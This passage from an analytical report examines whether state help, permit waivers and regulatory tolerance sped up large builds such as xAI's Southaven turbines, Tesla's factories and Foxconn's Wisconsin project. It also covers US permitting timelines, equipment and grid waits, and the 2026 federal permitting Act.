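There is little sign that the dispute slowed xAI's computing. No court or regulator had shut down a Southaven turbine by the end of November 2026, and xAI more than doubled the number of turbines there after the NAACP sent its notice in February. Tom's Hardware reported that Musk expected Colossus 2 to have about 1.2 million Nvidia Blackwell chips by the end of the year. In Memphis, the threat of a suit did lead xAI to remove turbines, but only after they had run for about a year.

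The time xAI gained by not waiting for a permit depends on how quickly it would have received one. Suppose it had applied on 25 July 2025, the day Mayo wrote to MDEQ, and had waited for the permit before installing anything.

| Pace of approval | Permit arrives | Delay to the first turbines |
|---|---|---|
| 55 days, as for the permanent Southaven plant | Mid-September 2025 | About 7 weeks |
| Five to six months, as in Memphis | Around the new year | About 5 months |
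| One year, the usual legal limit after a complete application | July 2026 or later | About a year |

The shortest estimate is probably too low. xAI would have needed time to prepare the air modelling, and officials might have demanded catalytic reduction on the large turbines, which takes time to install. They might also have refused the permit in an area with high ozone. But xAI could have applied earlier. The Memphis chamber announced Colossus 2 in March 2025, and if xAI had applied then, it could have had a permit by about September, assuming the review took as long as the one in Memphis. To do that, xAI would have had to choose its power site four months sooner, when it chose its data centre.

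Delaying the turbines would have delayed the computing only if the chips and the building were ready before the power. The NAACP alleges that xAI pushed to get electricity from the plant very quickly, which suggests that power was urgent.

Permitting was probably not the main delay for the permanent plant. MDEQ granted the permit in March 2026, but DeSoto County News reports that court documents put completion in early 2027, and the turbines are late. Tom's Hardware describes an even slower schedule, with xAI announcing in August that replacing the temporary turbines could take at least a year. Non-enforcement was valuable to xAI because it could get trailer-mounted turbines quickly and had no other power source of that size while it waited.

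xAI still faced legal risk, but only after the turbines were running. Tesla also built at its own risk near Berlin, but it had to put up security and could not start regular production without its permit. xAI started using the power at once, and its neighbours had no such security. Turbines are also easier to remove than a car factory, so an order to remove them would waste less construction, although it could leave very expensive chips without electricity.

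The maximum penalty for one continuous violation from 1 August 2025 to 30 November 2026 is about $60 million. If the court counted each of the NAACP's three claims as one violation, the maximum would be about $180 million, or less than 1% of xAI's announced $20 billion investment in Southaven. Counting every turbine separately would raise the maximum sharply, but courts can impose less.

An injunction would be a greater threat to xAI, and national security could matter more in that decision. Brown dismissed it as irrelevant to the government's power to end the suit, but to decide on an injunction she has to weigh the harm to both sides and the public interest. The more computing depends on the turbines, the stronger xAI's argument that switching them off would do too much damage. If the permanent plant opens and xAI removes the trailers before she rules, there will be nothing left to switch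 off, as happened in Memphis, and the case will be mainly about penalties.

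## Whether state help caused the speed

The estimates of time saved at Shanghai, Grünheide and Southaven each compare a real build with a hypothetical one that had to wait. For xAI's turbines in Southaven, the estimated saving ranged from seven weeks to a year, depending on how soon the hypothetical permit arrived. Comparing real builds with one another is a useful check on such estimates, provided that each build is timed between the same two events.

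The table counts months from the day the builder or the government committed to the site until the plant first did what it was built to do. The endpoint is full power for Hanford, the first deliveries or the formal start of production for the factories, and the first gas cargo or a running set of computers for the others. An asterisk marks builds that began with a finished building or ship, whose times should not be compared with the others.

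| Build | Kind of help | From commitment | From first site work | Approval time kept off the critical path | Other causes of speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanford B Reactor | Emergency override | 24 | 17 | Little for land, unknown for materials | Army money, design during construction |
| Tesla Shanghai | State sponsorship | 18 | 12 | Unknown, but the fast power line may have saved 4 to 8 months | Tesla's own capital, an import duty to escape |
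| Shanghai Megafactory | State sponsorship | 22 | 9 | Unknown | A much smaller plant, long preparation |
| Tesla Grünheide | Provisional approval | 28 | 25 | 12 to 24 months | Land already reserved for industry |
| Tesla Texas | Tax breaks | 21 | 21 | Up to 6 months, through permits bought with the land | A partly prepared site |
| Wilhelmshaven gas terminal* | Emergency override, provisional approval | 9.5 | 5.5 | Perhaps a year | An existing ship and jetty |
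| Colossus 1, Memphis* | Non-enforcement | 5 | 4 | Up to 6 months | An existing factory building, turbines on trailers |
| Foxconn, Wisconsin | State sponsorship, with approvals waived by law | Never finished as planned | Never finished as planned | Unknown | None that produced the planned factory |

Even the rows without an asterisk differ in important ways. Hanford's was the first full-scale plutonium reactor, so its designers had no earlier plant to copy. The count for Colossus 1 ends ten months before the site received its air permit, and the count for Texas starts about half a year after Tesla first approached the county. Only the three car factories share an owner and a product.

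### Three Tesla factories

Tesla's Texas plant stands on about 2,000 acres in Travis County, just outside Austin. The county gave Tesla US$60 million in tax breaks and rebates in return for jobs and investment, according to The Driven, but no emergency law or special exemption covered the site. Tesla scheduled rough grading to start on 17 July 2020, according to the company's presentation to the county, reported in Electrek's *Tesla aims for ‘first completion’ of Gigafactory Texas in May 2021*.

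The first complete Model Y came off the line in August 2021, while the plant was still in test operation. *Tesla Built Even Faster Here Than in Grünheide* (Deters and Heißler, 2023) reports that regular production began that autumn. Tesla could not deliver those cars until it had an EPA approval, which was probably the certificate a new car model needs before sale, not a permit for the factory. The plant opened on 7 April 2022, about two weeks after Grünheide (Fortune, 2022).

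Texas took 14 to 16 months from first site work to regular production, not counting the wait for EPA. Grünheide took 25 months and Shanghai at most 12. Shanghai had the most active state sponsor and was the quickest, as one would expect if the help caused the speed. But Texas came second without any waiver, well ahead of Grünheide, which had 19 provisional approvals.

Part of the gap between Texas and Grünheide depends on when the count starts. Deters and Heißler report that just under half a year passed between Tesla's first preliminary application to Travis County and the final approval of the project and its subsidies. The county approved the subsidies in July 2020, so Tesla probably first applied in late January. From then, Texas took about 20 to 22 months to reach regular production, compared with 26 to 27 months for Grünheide from the opening of its permit procedure. That narrows the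 gap from 9–11 months to 5–7, because most of the waiting in Texas came before digging began, while in Germany Tesla was felling trees six weeks after the procedure opened.

German officials also eased a permitting procedure that was heavier than the one in Texas, where Deters and Heißler found no public participation. Provisional approval brought Tesla closer to the schedule it could keep in Texas without special permission. Counting favours would therefore rank the two plants wrongly, because Grünheide needed more help to reach a later date.

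The Shanghai factory produced its first trial cars 289 days after groundbreaking, while the Texas factory took about 13 months, roughly three and a half months longer. Shanghai's fast power connection could explain the whole difference, but so could the ground in Texas. Almost two months into the work there, Electrek reported that crews were still mostly moving earth because the site needed more preparation than Tesla had expected. Pile drivers had been on site since mid-August but were little used. Labour, suppliers and building methods also differ between China and Texas, and with only one factory in each place, their effects can't be separated from the effect of the city's help.

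### Fast work under ordinary permits

The Texas plant is also a documented case of a very large factory built quickly under ordinary permits. Tesla benefited from the time an earlier owner had spent waiting for permits. A planned sand and gravel mine on the land had fallen through after its backers prepared traffic studies and obtained approval for access roads. According to Teslarati, county spokesman Hector Nieto said Tesla could begin work before announcing the location because it had inherited permits with the land.

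Tesla still had to file its own plans. It submitted the main site plan on 4 August 2020, according to Zabalist's *Giga Texas*, a page drawn from public records. The state's accessibility register lists a start date of 18 August and a cost of about $36 million for site works, including grading, drainage ponds and utilities (Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation, 2020). Two weeks is too short for an ordinary review of a plan that size, so the early work must have relied on the inherited permits or on some staged permission.

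Ordinary review of a later Tesla site plan took 175 days, from 30 April to 22 October 2021, according to Zabalist. If the main plan had taken as long and Tesla had waited for approval, work would have started in late January 2021 instead of summer 2020. The inherited permits may therefore have saved up to six months, though the two plans may not have been equally difficult to review.

Other paperwork came after construction had begun. Work on the general assembly hall, a $493 million building of 1.5 million square feet, began on 1 November 2020, more than a year before the date of its entry in the Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation's *Architectural Barriers Project Details Page* (2021). That register concerns access for disabled people, and it evidently did not delay construction. The county fire marshal certified parts of the plant before it opened, according to Teslarati's *Tesla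 is already compiling the paperwork necessary for Giga Texas’ smooth opening*. Inspectors in Shanghai had similarly accepted the factory there in sections. Tesla also has a state air permit, which it later applied to amend, according to the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality's *Plain Language Summary for New Source Review (NSR) Amendment*.

In 2024 Tesla used a new state law to exempt itself from Austin's environmental rules (Electrek, 2024), although the county's rules still applied. This was two years after the factory opened, so it can't have sped up the original construction.

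Sam Owen, who worked for an industrial developer in Austin, told the local press that opening a project the size of Tesla's Texas plant in 2021 would be "extremely impressive". Andy Linseisen, a city official, expected it to happen, according to Tesmanian. Tesla blamed German permitting when its Grünheide plant ran late, but the Texas plant also missed its 2021 date, by more than three months, without a court case or a public fight over its permits.

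### Two projects under German law

The Grünheide factory and the Wilhelmshaven LNG terminal opened in the same year under the same federal pollution law, and both builders started before they had a final permit. At Grünheide, the agency completed an environmental review and three public consultations, steps that the LNG Acceleration Act let officials skip or shorten at Wilhelmshaven. The terminal took 9.5 months from announcement to first use, and the factory took 28 months.

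Much of that gap of 18.5 months has nothing to do with approvals. Building the terminal took about 5.5 months, because the hardest part was already afloat. Tesla's fastest car factory, in Shanghai, took 12 months from groundbreaking. If Tesla had matched that in Germany, the factory would still have taken about 6.5 months longer than the terminal. The remaining 12 months or so cover everything else, including the review, Tesla's late decision to add a battery plant, the pandemic and slower construction, so the gentler rules probably saved less than that. Other terminals built under the same Act took longer, which also suggests that light rules could not make a slow construction job quick.

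Fortune (2022) reported that on the day Grünheide opened, Chancellor Scholz's government was aiming to cut permitting time in half. Halving Tesla's 26-month procedure would have delivered the permit in early 2021, when much of the factory had not been built. The earlier permit could have saved Tesla at most the eight months by which the plant missed its target, and perhaps no time at all if the plant was not ready for regular production any sooner.

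### Foxconn in Wisconsin

In July 2017 the Taiwanese electronics manufacturer Foxconn said it would spend $10 billion on an LCD panel factory in Wisconsin and employ up to 13,000 people. Two months later the state enacted 2017 Wisconsin Act 58, which offered about $3 billion, mostly in tax credits. The Act exempted the project from a state environmental impact statement. It also let Foxconn fill wetlands and reroute streams inside a special zone without the usual state permits, although the company had to pay to replace lost wetlands. Federal law and air permits still applied.

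The village of Mount Pleasant, south of Milwaukee, assembled roughly 3,000 acres for the project, partly by threatening to condemn the homes of people who didn't want to sell. By the end of April 2018 the state had issued the air permits and approved the use of water from Lake Michigan. Foxconn broke ground that June, less than a year after announcing the project, at a ceremony with President Trump.

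Foxconn has never made display panels in Wisconsin. It scaled down the planned factory in 2018, and in January 2019 executive Louis Woo said the company could not compete in making televisions in the United States. In 2021 Foxconn and the state revised their contract to offer up to $80 million in tax credits for 1,454 jobs and $672 million of investment.

Foxconn's buildings on the site include a main one of about a million square feet, several smaller ones and a large glass globe. The company makes servers and other electronics there. Microsoft began buying nearby land in 2023 and has built an AI data-centre campus called Fairwater, whose first phase it planned to open in early 2026.

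Foxconn had land, money and permits within a year, so missing approvals cannot explain why the display factory was never built. The company no longer had a product it thought it could sell. Most of the state's money depended on Foxconn creating jobs and investing, so Wisconsin never paid that part, but the village and county had already borrowed heavily for land, roads and water.

The help did speed up construction years later, but for another company, Microsoft, which found large cleared plots with roads and utilities, much as Tesla had found a half-prepared mine in Texas. Timing the data centre from Microsoft's purchase leaves out the years the village spent assembling the site.

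### Why famous builds are a poor sample

People study the Manhattan Project, Gigafactory Shanghai and Colossus because they were fast. A project that had the same state help and stalled usually gets attention only if the failure becomes a scandal, as Foxconn's did. Someone who compares only the fast projects will find state help in nearly all of them, but will not see how often projects with state help stalled.

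Governments tend to help projects that would have been fast anyway. A company with cash, a tested design and a reason to hurry is more likely to ask for help and to get it. Projects that receive help can therefore finish sooner than others even if the help made no difference.

Suppose governments help 80 of 100 urgent, well-funded projects and 20 of 100 ordinary ones. With or without help, 10% of the urgent projects and 1% of the ordinary ones set a record for speed. On average, 11 projects set records, and 8.2 of those had help. Half of all projects got help, but about three-quarters of the record-setters did. Helped projects were about three times as likely to set a record as the others, even though the help had no effect on their chances.

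A fairer sample would start from all the projects that sought approval. *NEPA Litigation Over Large Energy and Transport Infrastructure Projects* (Bennon and Wilson, 2023) comes closest to this for large American projects. It tracks 355 projects that completed a full federal environmental impact statement, the most demanding form of environmental review, between 2010 and 2018. By autumn 2022, only about 47% were complete and in operation. Another 24% were under construction, 16% were still in planning and 14% had been cancelled by their sponsors.

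Their sample also leaves out projects whose sponsors gave up during the review. If long reviews cause sponsors to give up, the worst cases are missing and the figures understate the burden of approvals.

### How long reviews and lawsuits take

People debating permitting in the United States often cite an average of 4.5 years for an environmental impact statement. The figure comes from the Council on Environmental Quality (2020), the White House office that oversees NEPA, and covers statements from 2010 to 2018. The median was 3.5 years. A few reviews that took more than a decade raise the average, so the median better describes a typical project.

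Reviews have since become shorter. The Council on Environmental Quality's *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2024)* (2025) covers 1,903 statements and measures the time up to the final statement, excluding the formal decision that typically follows about three months later. The median time fell from 3.2 years in 2010–2018 to 2.2 years in 2024, when agencies finished 41% of statements within two years.

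These figures measure elapsed time, including months when nobody was working on the review because the applicant was redesigning the project or looking for money. The Council does not identify the causes of delay. It also excludes reviews that the agency withdrew, and it groups statements by the year they were finished, so the 2024 figures omit long reviews that were still open. The Council suggests tracking every review begun in a given year, finished or not.

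Special treatment has not made reviews quick. FAST-41 is a federal programme that coordinates permits for large projects. ACORE's *Permitting Comments for Senate Environment and Public Works Committee* reports that by June 2024 projects in the programme still averaged about four years, and 32% exceeded the old average of four and a half. ACORE represents renewable-energy companies that want faster permits. The programme takes on complicated projects, which might have taken even longer without it.

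Lawsuits come on top. Opponents sued over 28% of the projects that Bennon and Wilson studied, a far higher share than the less than 1% for all federal actions under NEPA. The rate varied widely by type:

| Type of project | Average length of review | Share with a lawsuit |
|---|---|---|
| Solar farms | 2.4 years | 64% |
| Wind farms | 3.6 years | 38% |
| Transmission lines | 3.8 years | 31% |
| New highways | 9.6 years | 26% |

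Bennon and Wilson attribute part of this pattern to who pays. A private developer has its own money at stake during the review, so it may prefer to finish quickly and risk a lawsuit. A public highway agency can keep revising its study until there is little left to sue over. xAI took the developer's choice to an extreme in Memphis by skipping the review and leaving its opponents to sue.

*Reforming Permitting to Build Infrastructure* (Liscow 2025) reports that the median suit lasts 18 months when the opponents lose on every point and 2.5 years when they win on at least one, not counting appeals. If 28% of large projects face a suit and each suit delays a project by 18 months, the average delay across all large projects is about five months. That probably overstates the lost building time, because a builder can usually keep working unless the court orders a halt. Between 2001 and 2013, federal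 agencies reported an average of 115 NEPA suits a year and only 32 injunctions. But a lender may refuse to fund construction while a suit is open, and agencies write longer studies to prevent suits, even for projects that are never challenged in court.

Bennon and Wilson found that sued projects were more often cancelled, but they don't claim that the suits caused the cancellations, since an unpopular or badly planned project is more likely to be both sued and cancelled. Liscow, who favours limiting these suits, concedes that causality is hard to establish. *Taking Green Energy Projects to Court*, a study from the research institute Resources for the Future, notes that much of a renewable project's timeline falls outside the federal review. The Center for Progressive Reform, which defends the reviews, concludes that they are rarely the main cause of delay.

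### Waiting for the grid and for turbines

For American data centres and the power plants that serve them, the longest waits in 2025 and 2026 were mostly for equipment and grid connections.

| Wait | Typical length |
|---|---|
| Air permit | About 2 to 12 months, going by Memphis and Southaven |
| Full environmental impact statement | 2.2 years (median, 2024) |
| Lawsuit that opponents lose | 1.5 years (median) |
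| Large transformer | 1 to 3 years |
| Gas engine | 1 to 3 years |
| Large gas turbine | 2 to 4 years, or more than 5 |
| Grid connection for a new power plant | More than 5 years (median, from application to operation) |

The grid figure comes from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's 2026 data, which the law firm Foley & Lardner cites, and counts only plants that opened. Most applicants drop out, and in the PJM region, which stretches from the mid-Atlantic coast to Chicago, 76% of the projects that had joined the queue by 2020 never reached a connection agreement. Customers who want to draw power wait in a separate queue. In Texas, that queue grew from 63 gigawatts at the end of 2024 to 226 gigawatts a year later, and data centres made up 77% of it. Many of those requests are probably speculative, so the queue overstates real demand, but serious builders still have to wait in it.

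Sources disagree about how long buyers wait for large turbines. Foley & Lardner's *The Great Power Up* gives two to four years, while S&P Global reported that most manufacturers were quoting about five years or more. According to The Vanguard USA, a report from Oak Ridge National Laboratory puts some waits at more than five years. The wait depends on the model and on when the customer ordered. Rising prices are evidence of a real shortage. Utility Dive reported in 2026, citing research by the electricity industry's institute EPRI, that the average price had risen from about $2,000 to $3,000 a kilowatt in six months.

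Long waits for equipment reduce the time a permit waiver saves. Suppose a gas plant needs a year for its air permit and then two years to build, and the owner can order turbines on the first day. If the turbines arrive within two years, waiving the permit saves the full year. If they take two and a half years, it saves six months. If they take three years or more, it saves nothing, because the permit and construction would be finished by the time the turbines arrived. At the waits manufacturers were quoting in 2026, the air permit would not delay a new large gas plant.

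xAI escaped this because it could get trailer-mounted turbines at once, so even a short permit procedure would have been the longest wait. Other data-centre developers have since rushed for the same equipment, and waits for mobile turbines now stretch into the 2030s, according to Tom's Hardware's *Jet engine shortages threaten AI data center expansion*. A company that started today with the same tolerant officials could not count on the same gain.

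The shortages already affect construction. A Bloomberg report from April 2026 found that a third to a half of the US data centres planned for that year would probably be late or cancelled, and that only 5 of the 12 to 16 gigawatts planned were being built. Electrical Contractor, a trade magazine, names the turbine shortage as a leading reason, but also mentions the cost of the buildings and chip designs that change faster than developers can plan.

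Approvals also cause some of the wait for a grid connection. Connecting a large plant can require a new transmission line, and the transmission lines in Bennon and Wilson's sample spent an average of 3.8 years in federal review. A government that approved lines faster would shorten some of these waits, even though the data centre itself needed no federal review.

### The months that help saves

The comparisons can limit, but not exactly measure, how much of the speed came from state help. The closest comparison is between Tesla's factories in Grünheide and Texas, which make much the same car. Counted from the first application, Grünheide took five to seven months longer than Texas to reach regular production. Provisional approvals had probably saved Grünheide one to two years, so without them it would have been roughly one and a half to two and a half years slower than Texas. The approvals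 removed most of that disadvantage, but the comparison gives no reason to think they made Tesla faster than it could be under ordinary American permits.

The estimates for Shanghai and Wilhelmshaven are weaker because each depends on an assumption about how long an ordinary power connection or review would have taken.

Better estimates would need the dates when the permit, building, equipment and power became available, for projects with and without help, including those that failed. Companies rarely publish those dates, and governments that want credit for speed have little reason to ask for them. A claim that a government saved a builder a year is credible if the equipment was on site and the crews were ready while the permit was still pending. Tesla could have shown this for much of the work at Grünheide, but Foxconn could not have, because it had its permits in the spring of 2018.

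## Faster approval by general law, and local resistance to it

In each of Shanghai, Grünheide and Memphis, most of the state help went to one company at one site. A company that wants to build at 20 sites would have to win such help 20 times, often from different officials. Suppose each site has a 90% chance of getting prompt help, independently of the others. The chance of prompt help at all 20 is then about 12%. On average 18 sites would go ahead on time, but the company could not know in advance which ones, so it could not plan where to send its transformers and crews.

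A general rule reduces that uncertainty for the approvals it covers. It also takes less effort per project, since a state premier can run a task force for one car factory but not for every factory in the state. But all the sites then lose the rule at once if a court strikes it down or a new government repeals it.

### Federal orders since 2025

President Trump declared a national energy emergency on 20 January 2025 and told agencies to use emergency procedures to permit energy projects, as Mondaq's *Another Big Week For NEPA* (2025) recounts. The declaration covered oil, gas, coal, uranium and hydropower but left out wind and solar. In April the Interior Department, which manages much of the federal government's land, announced that it would finish environmental assessments for these projects in about 14 days instead of up to one year, and full impact statements in about 28 days instead of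 up to two years.

In May 2025 the department used the new procedure to approve the Velvet-Wood uranium mine in Utah within two weeks. The owner, Anfield Energy, did not break ground until November. Anfield also needed Utah's consent to restart the mill that would process the ore.

A second order, signed on 23 July 2025, covered data centres that add more than 100 MW of demand, along with the power plants and lines that serve them. It directed agencies to look for categorical exclusions that could spare these projects a detailed review, EPA to ease its rules, and the Army Corps of Engineers to consider a nationwide permit, which lets builders fill small areas of wetland without an individual decision. When the Corps renewed its nationwide permits in early 2026, it listed data centres among the developments that could use one of them to fill up to half an acre, though a large campus on wet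 ground could easily need to fill more.

The same order offered federal land. The Energy Department chose four of its sites for data centres that July and began seeking developers, hoping to have the first operating by the end of 2027. One of the four is Oak Ridge, where the Army condemned the land in 1942. A developer there has no private owners to buy out, but the lease is a federal action, so the project may need a NEPA review that it would have avoided on private land.

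EPA's changes to what a company may build before it has an air permit could help more projects, because they would also apply on private land. In September 2025 the agency told officials in Maricopa County, Arizona, that while waiting for its permit, a semiconductor company could build parts of its plant that emit nothing. The rule EPA proposed in 2026 would apply that reading nationwide. In the worked example at the start, building during the review gave a company with fast engineering most of the benefit of a waiver.

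In July 2025, Congress began letting developers pay 125% of the expected cost of an environmental review to receive an assessment within 180 days or a full statement within a year. For a study that would cost $2 million, the fee would be $2.5 million, which is small compared with the cost of a billion-dollar plant. Arnold & Porter's *Regulatory Fireworks* (2025) points out that the law sets no clear consequence if the agency accepts the fee and misses the deadline, and that smaller developers may wait longer as a result. An earlier draft of the law would have let developers pay to avoid judicial review altogether.

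In May 2025 the Supreme Court ruled in *Seven County* that judges should give agencies wide freedom to decide what an environmental review must cover. Lower courts have generally followed the ruling, according to National Law Review's *Recent Years Have Seen Major Shifts to the NEPA Landscape* (2026). The White House Council on Environmental Quality also repealed its NEPA regulations, which had bound all federal agencies, and told each agency to write shorter procedures.

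Developers wanted the changes written into a statute because a president can cancel an executive order in a day and agencies can rewrite their procedures again.

### Deadlines under the 2026 Act

Four senators, two from each party, introduced the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act on 30 September 2026. The Senate passed it by 62 votes to 33 on 19 November. The House accepted the Senate's text on 1 December by 249 to 176, and Trump signed it two days later. Most House Democrats voted against it, but 46 voted for it, as did 15 Democratic senators, according to the Ritz Herald (2026).

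The Act sets two deadlines, 90 and 120 days, for agencies to decide on a permit once the environmental review is finished. Press reports differ because The Ritz Herald gives only the first and Contractor's *House Passes Bipartisan Permitting Reform Bill* gives only the second. National Law Review's *Senate Permitting Bill Would Reshape Environmental Permitting And Reviews* (2026), which describes the bill as introduced, explains that agencies taking part in the review get 90 days and other agencies get 120. The law firm Cox, Castle & Nicholson's *Federal Reform Bill Promises Faster Permitting For Renewable Energy Projects* (2026) finds both deadlines in section 1106 of the text that the Senate passed. The two 60-day steps in the table come from the introduced bill.

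| Step | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Agency checks whether the application is complete | 60 days |
| Agency decides what level of review the project needs | 60 days |
| Environmental assessment | 1 year |
| Finding of no significant impact | 7 days after the assessment |
| Full environmental impact statement | 2 years |
| Lead agency's decision after a full statement | 45 days |
| Other federal permits, from agencies in the review | 90 days |
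| Other federal permits, from agencies outside it | 120 days |

A project that needs a full statement could thus wait about two and a half years for its last federal permit: two months to check the application, two years for the statement and four months for the remaining permits, if the two-year clock starts when the application is complete. The median full statement finished in 2024 took 2.2 years, slightly more than the Act allows. The deadlines would save the most time on the minority of reviews that take far longer. At the signing, Trump said the Act would cut approval of major projects "from more than 10 years to just a few months", according to Townhall's *Trump Signs Major Anti-Red Tape Legislation Into Law* (2026), but neither figure fits a typical project.

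The one-year and two-year limits already existed, so much depends on enforcement. Developers can still go to court over a missed deadline. The bill as introduced also restricted travel and controlled how work was allocated at agencies that published late, with an exemption for the secretary of defense, according to National Law Review's *Senate Negotiators Reach Agreement on Permitting Reform Text* (2026). Neither measure adds staff. Cox, Castle & Nicholson expects the value of the deadlines for solar and wind projects on federal land to depend on staffing and on whether developers are willing to press their case. Local officials can still stall a project on that land by issuing a list of next steps instead of a decision.

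The Act also gives agencies less to study. They must drop any alternative that does not meet the developer's goals, except not building, and they can ignore research published after the review formally begins. They can skip the federal review if a state or tribal one serves a "similar function", though the Act doesn't define that phrase. The introduced bill did not require agencies to invite comments on a draft impact statement, though federal regulations had required this for decades. Opponents would instead comment at the start, before they could read the agency's findings.

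### Lawsuits and revoked permits

The Act shortens the deadline for filing most claims about environmental reviews, endangered species, wetlands permits and energy approvals from six years to 150 days. This will have little effect on opponents who usually sue early to stop construction. It helps lenders more, because these claims can no longer be filed in the fifth year.

The consequences of a successful challenge have changed more. A court that finds a flaw in an environmental review can now only send the approval back to the agency, not cancel it. The agency has 180 days to correct the flaw, and the builder can keep working in the meantime. To get a preliminary injunction, opponents must show a likely violation of a federal law other than NEPA or the National Historic Preservation Act. Courts rarely halted projects over NEPA alone, so Cox, Castle & Nicholson considers the limit on canceling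 approvals more important than the limit on injunctions.

The Act also limits who can sue. Challengers to a NEPA review must show direct harm and must already have raised the same objection in detailed comments. Their cases go straight to a federal court of appeals, which removes one round of litigation. Opponents of nuclear projects currently raise NEPA objections in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's own hearings. National Law Review's *Senate Permitting Reform Would Reshape NEPA Review* (2026) suggests that the bill might require or allow the commission to remove such disputes from those hearings.

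The new limits on remedies do not cover claims under the Endangered Species Act or the main law on federal land. Cox, Castle & Nicholson expects opponents to rely on those laws instead, so the limits may reduce the number of halted projects less than they appear to.

Developers also feared government interference, particularly after the Trump administration acted against wind farms. Section 1401 generally bars agencies from revoking or suspending the approvals of fully permitted projects in effect on or after 6 November 2026. It does not protect projects still waiting for a permit. The section has the usual exceptions for court orders, serious violations of law and urgent new dangers, but it also exempts action taken "pursuant to any applicable law or regulation". An administration that wanted to stop a project would normally act under some law, so lenders cannot safely treat a permit as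 irrevocable until courts interpret that exception.

A developer can also sue if an agency delays or refuses one type of project in bad faith. Damages run from 50% to 100% of the expected construction cost, so the owner of a planned $1 billion wind farm could claim at least $500 million. But the owner would first have to prove that the agency had intentionally and substantially increased refusals or delays compared with the previous ten years. The Act does not define "substantial", and agencies do not consistently record their decisions by type of project.

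### Data centres and the cost of the grid

A new data centre can require a utility to build substations, power lines and power plants. If the utility spreads that cost over all its customers, households pay part of it. They may pay more if the data centre closes early or never opens.

The Act directs the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate transmission, to revise its pricing so that data centres pay a share of the existing grid's costs and any extra costs they cause. Utilities may not shift those extra costs to other retail customers. According to Sheppard's *BAAJA Permitting Reform* (2026), the owner of a new data centre must provide a financial guarantee or contribution before a utility builds for it, and the contract must let the utility keep recovering the cost even if the owner leaves. Contractor's *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of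 2026* (2026) reported that the bill as introduced applied these rules to data centres with a demand of 20 MW or more.

The Act recognises that states have the authority to go further and refuse service unless a data centre buys new generation or accepts limits on how much power it draws. The law that speeds up federal permits therefore also confirms a ground on which states can refuse data centres. A rich developer can meet these conditions more easily than a small one, but it cannot pay to get a turbine sooner.

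Another part of the Act could shorten the wait for grid power. It gives FERC more authority to approve certain interstate power lines if a state does not act within a set period, and it exempts some upgrades along existing routes from NEPA review. But a line approved in 2027 still has to be built, so data centres waiting for power in 2026 will see little benefit soon.

### The arguments for and against

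Supporters include labour unions, fossil-fuel companies and much of the clean-energy industry. Representative Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, argued that federal permitting had been easier for natural gas since 2005, and that wind and solar power are of little use without transmission lines. He also wanted technology companies to pay the full cost of powering their data centres.

Supporters' economic estimates are large and hard to compare. Trump spoke of $2 trillion in blocked projects. Energy Secretary Chris Wright said that more than $1 trillion of projects had approval and funding but were waiting on permits, CBS News reported. Administration officials told reporters that the Act could unlock $1.5 trillion of energy investment, according to AP's *Trump signs bill to speed up permitting for energy projects*. None of these totals separates projects that would start as soon as they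 had a permit from those that would still have to wait for turbines, customers or a grid connection.

Jared Huffman, the senior Democrat on the House Natural Resources Committee, called the Act the most sweeping rollback of environmental protections in modern history. Other opponents accepted the need for reform but objected to this version. Chrissy Houlahan, a Pennsylvania Democrat who had worked on permitting for years, said it constrained the courts and weakened environmental standards. Some Democrats wanted to wait until January 2027, when their party would control both chambers and could negotiate better terms. They also feared that Trump would use the faster procedures for oil and gas while continuing to block wind farms, and the loopholes in section 1401 give that fear some basis.

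Native American tribes objected mainly to the changes in historic preservation. Federal agencies must consider how a project would affect historic and sacred places. Under the Act, a change to the view or sound of such a place counts only if it directly and significantly harms the qualities that earned the place protection. Wind turbines visible from a sacred mountain may no longer count. Before passing the bill, the Senate extended the time to object from 30 to 45 days and removed a clause that made some consultation with tribes optional. But tribes still enter the process only after the agency has set the boundaries of the review and made its first findings, according to Holland & Knight's *Senate Passes Bipartisan Permitting Reform Package; House Action Is Next* (2026). A further package of changes failed when two Oregon senators objected to the terms for voting on amendments.

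The supporters' case is strongest for long power lines, pipelines and projects on federal land, which need federal consent and often face lawsuits. It is weaker for factories and data centres on private land.

### What federal law does not reach

The Act mostly changes NEPA and the federal laws on water, endangered species, historic places and electricity. A data centre on private land, with no wetlands to fill and no federal money, may need none of the approvals that the Act speeds up. According to Akin's *Senate Unveils Bipartisan Comprehensive Permitting Reform Bill* (2026), the introduced bill also confirmed that NEPA does not cover private projects with little or no federal involvement. Those projects already avoided most federal reviews, so the clause does more to give them legal certainty than to speed them up.

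Such a project still needs zoning, an air permit and a power supply, which depend largely on local and state offices and the utility. The 2026 Act sets no deadline for the air permit. The federal government can influence some of these decisions, for example through EPA's rules on air permits, but it cannot order a county to rezone a farm.

Water is a partial exception, because a state can block some federal permits by refusing to certify that a project meets its water standards. Under the Act, the state may consider only water quality when deciding, and if sued over a refusal, it must prove its case by clear and convincing evidence. If it doesn't decide within a year, or nine months for interstate pipelines and power lines, it can no longer block the permit.

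Residents bring zoning suits under state law, so the 150-day limit does not apply to them. In August 2025 a Virginia judge cancelled the rezoning for the Digital Gateway, a plan for dozens of data centres on about 2,100 acres in Prince William County, because the county had not given proper notice of its hearing. The developers had won the council vote nearly two years earlier. A builder can still lose its approval over a faulty newspaper notice for a county hearing, even though a faulty environmental review no longer has that effect under the federal Act.

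### Local moratoria and the Texas pause

A moratorium is a temporary halt on new applications, usually while a council writes rules for a kind of building it has not dealt with before. In August 2025 St. Charles, Missouri, adopted a one-year moratorium on data centres after residents fought a proposed campus near the wells that supply the city's water. Several counties in Georgia also adopted moratoriums that year.

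Data Center Watch, a project of the security firm 10a Labs, counted $98 billion of American data-centre projects that opponents blocked or delayed between late March and June 2025. That total uses each project's announced value and includes delayed projects that may still go ahead, so it overstates what opponents have stopped for good.

Developers can often get around a local refusal by changing their plans or going elsewhere. In August 2025, Tucson's city council voted unanimously against annexing the land for Project Blue, a large data-centre campus that would have used city water. The developer kept the site, which lay outside the city limits, switched to a design cooled mainly by air and sought power from the local utility. State regulators approved the power contract that December. The council's vote delayed the project and changed its design but didn't stop it. A builder with many possible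 sites is in a stronger position, because it can drop sites where it meets opposition, as long as refusals don't spread faster than it can move.

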